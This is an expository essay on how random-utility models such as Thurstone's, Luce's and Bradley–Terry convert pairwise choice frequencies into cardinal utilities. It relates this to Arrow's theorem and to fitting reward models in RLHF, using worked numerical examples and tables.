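# Random-utility models as a route from ordinal comparisons to cardinal rewards

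## What does Arrow's theorem assume about people's preferences, and what does a reward need?

A random-utility model is a statistical model of choice that gives each option a value with a fixed part and a random part, and predicts that a person picks the option with the highest total. The random part changes from one occasion to the next, so the same person may choose differently when offered the same two options again. The model relates how often each option is chosen to the difference between the fixed parts. Companies that build AI systems ask people only to pick the better of two answers, then use models of this kind to turn those comparisons into a reward, a number that steers a system's training.

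In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn several people's rankings into one group ranking while meeting a few mild-looking conditions. The procedures he considered take only rankings as input. A numerical reward seems to contain more information than a ranking, so turning comparisons into numbers might add information that Arrow left out.

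### Rankings and scales

A ranking puts options in order from better to worse, perhaps with ties. Someone who ranks three responses A, B and C in that order can record the ranking with numbers, say 8, 5 and 1, which economists call utilities. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) gives the standard definitions of ordinal and cardinal utility. Utility is ordinal if every order-preserving change to the numbers leaves the information the same. It is cardinal if the only changes that do so are changes of zero and unit, which replace each utility u with a + bu, where b is positive. A statement about utilities has meaning only if it stays true under every change that leaves the information the same.

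| | A | B | C | Step from C to B | Step from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Squared | 64 | 25 | 1 | 24 | 39 |
| Times ten, plus three | 83 | 53 | 13 | 40 | 30 |

All three rows give the same ranking, so they are interchangeable as ordinal utilities. They are not all interchangeable as measures of difference, because the larger step is between B and A in the squared row and between C and B in the other two. Multiplying by ten and adding three keeps the steps in the ratio four to three, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios of temperature differences. Measuring preference intensity, meaning how much more a person prefers one option to another, requires cardinal utilities.

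### What Arrow proved

Majority voting among three people is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose three annotators, people who compare AI responses and say which is better, rank three responses as follows:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator's own ranking is consistent, but the majority preference forms a cycle, so whichever response the group chooses, two of the three would prefer another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this puzzle to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

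Arrow asked whether some other procedure would do better. In its modern form the theorem covers any finite group and at least three options, and it places five conditions on the procedure:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Any two options stand in some order or tie, and if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
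- If everybody strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is Arrow's independence condition, in full "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
- Nobody is a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's whatever the others think.

No procedure meets all five. Arrow gave a short proof for two people that shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the first person prefers x to y, the second prefers y to x, and the group sides with the first. By independence, the group must then rank x above y whenever the two have these preferences, wherever either of them ranks z. Now let the first person rank x, y, z and the second y, z, x. The group still puts x above y, and it puts y above z because both people do, so by transitivity it puts x above z. Only the first person prefers x to z, so the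 first person now prevails on that pair too. Repeating the step shows that the first person prevails on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

The group can therefore never side with either person, and must tie any two options they disagree about. This rule also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the first person ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group must too. They disagree about y and z, so the group ties those, which puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so the group must tie those as well.

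Voting rules used in practice avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up one of his conditions, usually independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they can still disagree about which option should win. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters whose majority preferences over three options form a cycle. Three well-known rules pick three different winners from those voters' rankings.

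### Where intensity drops out

Arrow's framework imposes the restriction to rankings in two places. The more obvious one is the input, which consists only of each person's ranking. Someone who barely prefers A to B therefore submits the same ranking as someone who strongly prefers A.

A ranking gives some indication of how strongly a voter prefers A to B, because the voter may place other options between them. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position, uses this information, but Arrow's independence condition rules it out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins. The group's ranking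 of A and B has reversed although no voter has changed their mind about the two, which violates independence. Position is also a poor guide to strength, since it depends on which other candidates are on the list. Arrow concluded that taking individual rankings as input and imposing independence together rule out any interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

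Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences and comparisons of utility between people. His 1950 paper assumes that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". In his 1951 book, in a passage that List quotes, he adds that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Lionel Robbins had already argued in 1932 that introspection cannot measure what goes on in another person's mind. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Arrow could accept that people's preferences differ in strength, and even that the strength might be measurable, but still have no use for the measurements, because nothing determines how much of one person's preference outweighs another's.

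In 1963, Arrow gave another reason for the independence condition, which is that we can observe preferences only among the options actually available. According to the encyclopedia, this reason is not enough to support the condition. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but the condition still excludes their opinions of Nader from the comparison of Bush with Gore.

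Arrow's reasoning mixes two claims, one about measuring a single person's utility and one about adding up the utilities of several people. Somebody could accept that one person's utility can be measured and still reject sums across people, and Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to numerical utilities to separate the two cases. Blackorby and Bossert, in a handbook chapter on social choice, consider richer information about well-being the most promising way out of Arrow's result. Arrow came some way towards this view, remarking in a 2012 interview that voters who grade candidates as good, very good or bad give information that the theorem does not allow for.

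### How RLHF makes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to human comparisons and trains an AI model to score highly on it. For each comparison, a language model produces two responses to a text, called a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no correct answer to check against.

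Some interfaces ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, almost all developers still reduce each label to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward, which discards any intensity the annotator reported.

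Developers next fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number. They choose numbers that make the recorded choices likely, usually using the Bradley–Terry model, which equates the log-odds of a choice with a difference in utility. Conitzer and colleagues note that this step assumes all annotators' labels reflect the same true reward, apart from noise. If the annotators want different things, fitting one function to their labels amounts to combining their preferences, the kind of problem Arrow studied.

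In the last step developers train the language model to raise its average reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the aim in its classical form, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(new model, original model).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. KL measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from those of the original, and β sets how much movement the developers tolerate.

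### Why an average needs more than a ranking

If a model could give the best response to every prompt, a ranking would be enough, because the top response has the highest reward under any order-preserving change of the numbers. But a language model draws its responses at random, so training has to compare the average rewards of different mixtures of responses. Suppose one model always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and C the other half. With the original rewards of 8, 5 and 1 for A, B and C, the first model averages 5 and the second 4.5. With the squared rewards, the first averages 25 and the second 32.5. Squaring preserves the ranking of the responses but changes which model has the higher average.

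Arrow's framework contains no such mixtures. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Arrow stated the theorem for an unstructured set of options, most naturally understood as options whose description everyone knows for certain. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi instead built a theory of social welfare on expected utility, the average of utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Such averages are usually justified by a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, there are cardinal utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single numerical reward, but objects that the axioms hardly ever hold for annotators, whose preferences drift and depend on framing. A more basic problem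 is that the theorem derives its scale from choices between gambles, while annotators compare one definite text with another.

The average also runs over prompts. Suppose a change in training improves the response to one prompt from B to A and worsens the response to another from B to C, with rewards of 8, 5 and 1 for A, B and C on both prompts. The change gains 3 and loses 4, so it is not worth making. If the rewards are squared, it gains 39 and loses 24, so it is worth making. Adding a constant to the rewards of every response to one prompt shifts every model's average equally, but stretching the scale for only one prompt can change which model wins. Yet annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so none of their labels provides a direct comparison between a gain on one prompt and a loss on another.

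The penalty in the training objective makes differences in reward matter even for a single prompt. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, each response has a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β · r), where r is its reward. This multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(β · d), where d is the difference in their rewards. With β equal to 1, a difference of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Squaring the rewards raises that difference to 39, which multiplies the odds by nearly 10^17. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the solution, and doubling every reward has the same effect on it as doubling β. Training therefore needs cardinal utility exactly as defined.

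Arrow observed that a society needs only an ordering of the options to choose the best one available, not a measurable quantity of welfare. Even a procedure that avoided Arrow's impossibility result would therefore produce only a group ranking, which RLHF could not average.

Any further information in the comparisons must lie in how often people choose each option. Arrow assumes that each individual has a fixed preference over every pair, so asking twice would add nothing, but real annotators sometimes change their answers. Suppose an annotator picks A over B nine times in ten and B over C six times in ten. A random-utility model with the same noise in every comparison would use these probabilities to place A further above B than B is above C. Whether such probabilities supply the cardinal information that Arrow's inputs lack, for a single annotator and for a group whose members also disagree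 with one another, depends partly on what the noise measures. It might reflect how strongly people care, or only how inconsistently they answer. An annotator who splits six to four between B and C may hardly care which wins, or may care a great deal but find the two hard to tell apart, and the labels would look the same in both cases.

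## How do Thurstone, Luce and Bradley–Terry turn choice frequencies into numbers?

In the 1920s, psychologists used inconsistent answers to measure perception. A person who lifts the same two weights a hundred times might call the first heavier 73 times. That frequency depends on how far apart the weights feel, so a model of this relationship can convert the frequency into a perceived distance.

### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

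The American psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things with no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he started from the fact that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and inferred that the impression an object makes fluctuates. On his scale, the impressions of an object x follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre u(x) and standard deviation σ.

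In the simplest case, every object has the same σ and the impressions vary independently. The observer picks x over y whenever the impression of x is the higher of the two. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, here with centre u(x) − u(y) and standard deviation σ√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

p(x, y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To go from frequencies to distances, one runs the formula backwards. A frequency of 73% corresponds to z = 0.61, and multiplying by √2 gives a distance of 0.87σ.

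Thurstone called this Case V, the last and simplest of five cases. The full law gives each object its own σ and allows the impressions of two objects to be correlated, as when an observer in a generous mood thinks better than usual of both. It replaces σ√2 with √(σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy), where r is the correlation. Even if r is assumed to be the same for every pair, solving the full law takes at least five objects, which give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns.

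Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. His companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, where B's spread is 1.5 times A's and C's is 1.5 times B's. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Impressions of C vary more, so C has to be further above B on the scale to be preferred as often.

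Thurstone first stated the law for one observer who judges each pair often enough to produce a proportion. He then extended it to groups in which each judge compares each pair once, so that p is the group's choice probability. This extension assumes that impressions are normally distributed across people, which Thurstone thought safe for a group "not split in some curious way".

### Ratios of strength

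The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to a similar model from chess. In many tournaments some players meet more often than others, so counting wins is unfair. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player a positive strength v and set

p(x, y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

So a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier, Zermelo simply asserted the formula and then worked out how to estimate the strengths. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and it is now named after them.

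Dividing p(x, y) by p(y, x) gives odds of v(x)/v(y). If u(x) stands for ln v(x), the log-odds are u(x) − u(y), and

p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Mathematicians call this S-shaped curve the logistic function. Bradley and Terry recommended using logarithms to judge differences because the logarithms lie on a linear scale (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, 2000).

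In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed requiring the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The formula also follows from this requirement. Let v(x) be the odds of x over any fixed reference option z. The odds of x over y are then the odds of x over z times the odds of z over y, which is v(x)/v(y).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe Thomas Jech's argument for multiplying odds in this way. Jech considers players A and C, who never meet but both play B. He counts A as better if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as better if both results go the other way, and ignores the remaining outcomes. The odds in A's favour are then the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, as Good required. Jech thought this the only correct way to compare players in an incomplete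 tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio without assuming hidden impressions. His choice axiom applies to menus of any size. If a smaller menu containing x is part of a larger one, the axiom requires the probability of choosing x from the larger menu to equal the probability that the choice from the larger menu falls in the smaller one, times the probability of choosing x from the smaller menu alone.

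Suppose a person choosing among three responses picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. They pick A or B 90% of the time, so under the axiom, they pick A with probability 60/90, or two thirds, when only A and B are on offer. The odds of A over B are two to one on both menus. In general, let the strength v(x) be the probability of choosing x from the full menu. The axiom then gives p(x, y) = v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)) for every pair. On a larger menu, the probability of choosing x is v(x) divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options.

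Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that Luce's choice axiom places no restriction on data consisting only of pairs. Luce's derivation therefore needs data that RLHF rarely collects, and any test using pairs has to rely on the multiplication of odds.

### Noise that gives the logistic curve

Thurstone's theory describes impressions nobody can observe, but it makes the same predictions as Luce's axiom, a rule about observable choice frequencies, if the noise in those impressions follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, and credits the result to Eric Holman and A.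 A. J. Marley.

The proof starts with a waiting time T that has a constant chance of ending at every moment, so T is exponential, and we set its mean to 1. Then −ln T has the Gumbel distribution, because −ln T is below t exactly when T is above exp(−t), which has probability exp(−exp(−t)).

Now give each option a fixed utility of ln v(x) and add independent Gumbel noise. The total is ln v(x) − ln T, or ln(v(x)/T), with a separate T for each option. The option with the highest total is the one with the smallest T/v(x), which is itself a waiting time that ends at an average rate of v(x). Choosing between x and y is therefore like waiting to see which of two alarms rings first, when they ring at random at rates v(x) and v(y). The chance that x rings at time t while y is still silent is proportional to v(x)exp(−v(x)t) · exp(−v(y)t). Summing over all times gives

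∫₀^∞ v(x) exp(−(v(x) + v(y))t) dt = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

With more options there are more alarms, and the sum of their rates goes in the denominator, exactly as in Luce's formula.

Pairwise comparisons cannot show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott proves that other distributions give the same probabilities for every pair, but that only the Gumbel distribution remains possible once people also choose among three options. Any disturbance that affects both options equally, such as a good mood, cancels out of the comparison.

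Yellott also derives Gumbel noise from the requirement that duplicating every option equally should not change choice probabilities. For example, if someone is offered equal numbers of identical cups of coffee, tea and milk, the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on how many cups of each there are. Luce's axiom is much less plausible when only one drink is duplicated. It implies that a person equally likely to choose coffee or tea would choose coffee two times in three if offered a second identical cup of coffee.

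### Log-odds that add up

All these models have the form p(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y)), where the link function F is an increasing function that turns utility differences into probabilities. The utility difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the models predict the choice probability for any one of these pairs from the probabilities for the other two.

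Suppose one annotator chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. For each pair, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, and the log-odds are 0.995. Adding the log-odds gives 1.99, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the annotator will choose A over C 88% of the time. In Thurstone's model, each frequency corresponds to z = 0.613. The z-scores add up to 1.23, so the predicted frequency for A over C is Φ(1.23), or about 89%.

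The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies. It also includes a model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, which Yellott analyses. In Dawkins's model, each option has a threshold, and a level of excitation varies randomly. An option is chosen when the excitation passes its threshold but not the other option's.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C: Bradley–Terry | A over C: Thurstone, equal spreads | A over C: Dawkins |
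|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 73% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Hamilton and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar in practice. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two models' predictions of how often A beats C differ by about one percentage point. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for that gap to exceed two standard errors. The models differ more, proportionally, over near-certain choices. If both probabilities are 90%, C should beat A about once in 82 comparisons according to Bradley–Terry and about once in 190 according to Thurstone.

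Additivity is the part of these models that data can refute. If the annotator chose A over B, B over C and A over C each 73% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry utilities would match all three frequencies. With ten responses, the model has only nine free utility differences to match the frequencies for 45 pairs. Equivalently, Bradley–Terry requires the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A to equal the probability of making the three opposite choices. In the 73% example, these probabilities are 14% and 5%. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu gives a weaker condition for some scale of differences to exist when F is not fixed in advance.

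This kind of test needs comparisons that form a loop. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that without loops, every possible set of frequencies fits the model perfectly. If annotators compare only two responses to a prompt, their labels for that prompt will always fit the Bradley–Terry model, even if it describes the annotators badly.

### Fitting the reward

RLHF developers estimate rewards by maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used to rate chess players. For each comparison, let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons, and developers choose the rewards that maximise it. In practice they take logarithms and minimise the sum of ln(1 + exp(−d)), which Halpern and colleagues give as the standard training loss.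 A recorded choice with a modelled probability of 73% adds 0.31 to the loss, and one with a probability of 27% adds 1.31.

Suppose annotators compared A with B a hundred times and chose A in 73 of them. With d now standing for the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss is

73 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 27 ln(1 + exp(d)).

The loss is lowest where 1/(1 + exp(−d)) equals the observed frequency, 0.73, so the fitted difference d is the log-odds of that frequency, 0.99. With more than two options, the fit may not match the observed frequency for every pair, but it makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. This is why it behaves much like a Borda count on pooled data.

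Few pairs of AI responses are compared a hundred times. Halpern and colleagues describe the data as covering only a sparse set of the possible pairs, with labels from a small sample of people. A reward model computes rewards from the text of the prompt and response, so training on one comparison also affects the rewards of similar texts. The choice frequency implied by a fitted reward difference is therefore usually an extrapolation, and it describes a randomly drawn annotator, whereas Thurstone's law started from proportions that one observer had actually produced.

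### No fixed zero or unit

Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Multiplying every strength in Zermelo's version by the same number likewise preserves their ratios. A convention is therefore needed to choose among the equivalent sets of numbers, and Zermelo made the strengths of all the players in the tournament add up to 100.

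The unit is open too. If s is the noise scale, the spread of the random part of utility, then

p(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / s),

and multiplying every utility and s by ten changes nothing. Suppose one annotator's utilities for A and B differ by 1, with a noise scale of 1, and another's differ by 10, with a noise scale of 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model both choose A 73% of the time, and the fit gives both a difference of 1. Further comparisons would not help, as long as the second annotator's utilities and noise are ten times larger throughout. Yellott proves the same for Thurstone's equal-variance case, where every choice of average noise, spread and correlation is equivalent to independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

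Statisticians usually use the noise as the unit of measurement. Koyejo, in the Stanford lecture *Human Preference Models*, describes standardising the variance as the common approach. This can be done in several ways, which give different numbers for the same choice frequency. If one option is chosen over another 73% of the time, the difference between them is 0.87 when the unit is the spread of a single impression in Thurstone's model, 0.61 when it is the spread of the difference between two impressions, and 0.99 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

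Using noise as the unit of utility has a practical effect in RLHF. If the scale of annotators' noise halved while their fixed utilities stayed the same, every fitted difference would double. Training would then push the language model towards the preferred responses as if the developers had doubled β, although nobody cared more about the outcome.

The fit also gives strengths a common unit across prompts. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that strengths in separate groups of options are unrelated unless a chain of comparisons connects the groups. No comparisons connect different prompts, so each prompt forms at least one group of its own, with its own zero. But within every group, a difference of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1. Treating a gain of 1 on a poem as equal to a loss of 1 on medical advice therefore assumes that the noise scale is the same for both.

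### Choices that never vary

Suppose annotators choose A over B in all ten comparisons between them, and neither response appears in any other comparison. The loss, 10 ln(1 + exp(−d)), keeps falling as the difference d rises, so no finite difference minimizes it. The loss per comparison is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10.

Comparisons with other options can prevent this. If A also beats a third response C nine times in ten, and C beats B nine times in ten, the fitted difference between A and B is about 4.6. Lester Ford gave the general condition in 1957, as Glickman recounts. For every division of the options into two groups, some member of the second group must have beaten some member of the first at least once. If the condition fails because one group has won all its comparisons with the other, the losers' estimated strengths shrink towards zero relative to the winners'.

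The model thus treats a perfectly consistent preference as infinitely strong. Yet an annotator may always prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and still think the mistake hardly matters. In small samples, perfect consistency can also arise by chance. Someone with a 90% chance of picking A each time will pick it in all ten of ten comparisons about a third of the time.

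Glickman notes that Bayesian methods avoid the problem by starting from a prior distribution, an assumption about which strengths are likely. This makes the estimates finite, but for unanimous choices their size depends on the prior and the number of comparisons. A crude version adds half a win to each side. Ten wins out of ten then give a difference in strength of 3.0, and a hundred out of a hundred give 5.3, even if the annotators' preference is equally weak in both cases.

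Luce's original theory excluded pairs in which one option always wins. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves what the choice axiom implies without that restriction. A person first uses a fixed ranking to discard every option that ranks below another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their strengths. If A always beats B, the choices therefore reveal only that A ranks higher and give no cardinal information about the pair. This seems a more accurate description of the spelling example than an infinite difference.

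### Luce's axiom and Arrow's condition

Economists often call both Luce's choice axiom and Arrow's independence condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1977 Luce himself called his axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation of K. J. Arrow's famed principle". But Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, warn against confusing the independence in Luce's axiom with Arrow's "entirely different property".

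Luce's axiom requires that removing C from the menu leave unchanged the odds that a person chooses A over B. Arrow's condition applies to a group choosing from a fixed menu, and requires that the group's ranking of A and B stay the same when its members change their minds only about C.

Luce's remark does hold for another of Arrow's principles. In his work on individual choice, Arrow required that someone who picks A from a large menu also pick A from any smaller menu that contains it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify this as the principle Luce meant, and prove that the choice axiom is, in a precise sense, its probabilistic version.

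A fitted Bradley–Terry model always satisfies Luce's axiom, because the ratio v(A)/v(B) does not involve C, but it can violate Arrow's condition. If we treat the three rankings in the earlier Borda example as comparisons between every pair of candidates, B has eight wins to A's seven, and the fitted model places B above A. When the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to six wins and the refitted model places A above B, as the Borda count did.

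Pattanaik and Barrett assume that each person's choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom, and that the group's do too. The group's probability of choosing x over y must depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that pair, which is Arrow's condition in probabilistic form, and must be at least as high as the lowest of them. They prove that, under these conditions and a mild one about larger menus, the group's choice probabilities always equal those of one particular person, whatever the others' are.

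Their proof uses cases in which some people choose with certainty. If every probability lies strictly between zero and one, a group can average its members' log-odds, which satisfies the remaining conditions without making anyone a dictator. When someone chooses with certainty, their log-odds are infinite, and the average is undefined if two people are certain of opposite choices. The average also gives a unit of log-odds the same weight for everyone, even if their noise scales differ.

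## Does the scale come from the data or from the model?

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models each assume a particular link function, so the rewards they produce depend on that function as well as on people's choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Gérard Debreu left the link function unspecified and proved that, under two conditions, one person's choice probabilities are enough to determine a scale of utility differences.

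### Debreu's theorem

Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, sets out both conditions. The quadruple condition requires that, for any four options,

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d).

Suppose an annotator chooses response A over B 70% of the time and C over D 60% of the time. If choice probabilities rise with utility differences, u(A) − u(B) must be larger than u(C) − u(D). Adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides shows that u(A) − u(C) is larger than u(B) − u(D), so the annotator must choose A over C more often than B over D, as the quadruple condition requires.

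The other condition, solvability, requires a rich set of options. If p(a, b) is at least π and p(a, c) is at most π, for some probability π strictly between 0 and 1, there must be an option e for which p(a, e) is exactly π.

When both conditions hold, Debreu's theorem guarantees a utility function u such that

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, note that any two functions with this property differ only in their zero and unit. They proved a similar theorem of their own, which shows where the uniqueness comes from. We can give a poor response C the value 0 and a good response A the value 1. Davidson and Marschak call a response B a stochastic midpoint if the annotator chooses A over B exactly as often as B over C. Equal probabilities mean equal differences in value, so B has the value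 1/2. The midpoint between B and A has the value 3/4, the midpoint between C and B has 1/4, and further midpoints locate any response between C and A as precisely as one likes.

This procedure builds the scale without assuming how large a difference in utility corresponds to a probability of, say, 73%. Plotting the probabilities against the differences on the resulting scale then gives the link function, so it doesn't have to be assumed. If the log-odds in such rich data add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires, they measure differences on a scale of this kind, and by Debreu's theorem every other such scale differs from it only in its zero or unit.

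Some consistent patterns of choice fail the quadruple condition. Ryan gives an example in which no advantage, however large, raises an option's choice probability above 75%. Two good responses A and B might then each beat a poor response C 75% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time. These choices still satisfy a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if someone chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. But no scale of differences fits these choices, because A would need a higher value than B to beat it 60% of the time, and would then have to beat C more often than B does.

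Choices made with certainty cause the same trouble. Someone offered six cents or five cents always takes six, and someone offered $5,000 or nothing always takes the $5,000. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, one extra cent would be worth as much as $5,000, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They therefore assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and admit that they have no version of the theorem without this assumption.

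### A finite set of options

Solvability requires that if an annotator chooses A over B 70% of the time, then for every probability between 50% and 70% there is some option over which the annotator would choose A exactly that often. Gambles can meet this requirement because their odds vary continuously, but a finite set of options, such as ten responses to a prompt, can meet it only if the annotator is equally likely to choose either option in every pair.

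Choice probabilities for a finite set of options put the utility differences in order, but many sets of utilities may fit the same order. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures with rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which places B two thirds of the way from C to A. Without the logistic curve, the probabilities imply only that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, so B is more than halfway from C to A.

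| Position of B, with C at 0 and A at 1 | Difference chosen 73% of the time (A over B) | Difference chosen 88% of the time (B over C) | Difference chosen 95% of the time (A over C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.67 (Bradley–Terry) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

In every row, larger differences go with higher probabilities, so some increasing link function fits the row perfectly. We can single out the middle row only by assuming that the link function is logistic.

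More options usually narrow the range. Davidson and Marschak point out that options spaced equally in utility remove it, because equal probabilities for neighbouring options then fix every position. But a finite set also makes it harder to tell whether any scale exists. Dana Scott showed in 1964, as Ryan recounts, that the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee one, because the inequalities for the whole set can contradict one another even when every group of four options satisfies the condition.

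Response times can make up for some of what a finite set lacks. *Time will tell* (2018) studies models that, like Debreu's, tie choices to utility differences. It proves that if researchers record both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes, data on A against C and B against C predict the exact probability of choosing A over B. Without response times, choice frequencies predict only which of A and B the person would choose more often, and not in every case.

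RLHF data usually contain much less than this. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and raters choose A 73% of the time. Without the logistic assumption, this shows only that A ranks above B. If the preferred response on another prompt is chosen 60% of the time, we can conclude that the difference in reward is larger on the first prompt only by assuming that both prompts share the same link function. The quadruple condition cannot test that assumption without comparisons across prompts.

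### Random rankings instead of utilities

Block and Marschak (1959) proved in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that, on a finite set of options, any random-utility model makes the same predictions as a model without utilities. In that model, a person has only a ranking of the options, which changes at random from one occasion to the next.

*Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) proves that any random-utility model can be replaced by random rankings with the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. A person's choice depends only on the order of the options' totals (fixed utility plus noise). If each ranking is given the probability that the totals fall in that order, the random rankings produce the same choice probabilities as the totals on every menu. In the other direction, random rankings of three options become a random-utility model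 when the options in each ranking are given totals of 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst.

In the alarm version of Luce's model, if A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, their alarms ring at random at those rates, and the order in which they ring is the ranking. A rings first with probability 4/7. If it does, B rings before C with probability 2/3, because their rates are 2 and 1. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21. The probabilities of the other five rankings can be calculated in the same way.

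| Ranking, best to worst | First place × second place | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 |

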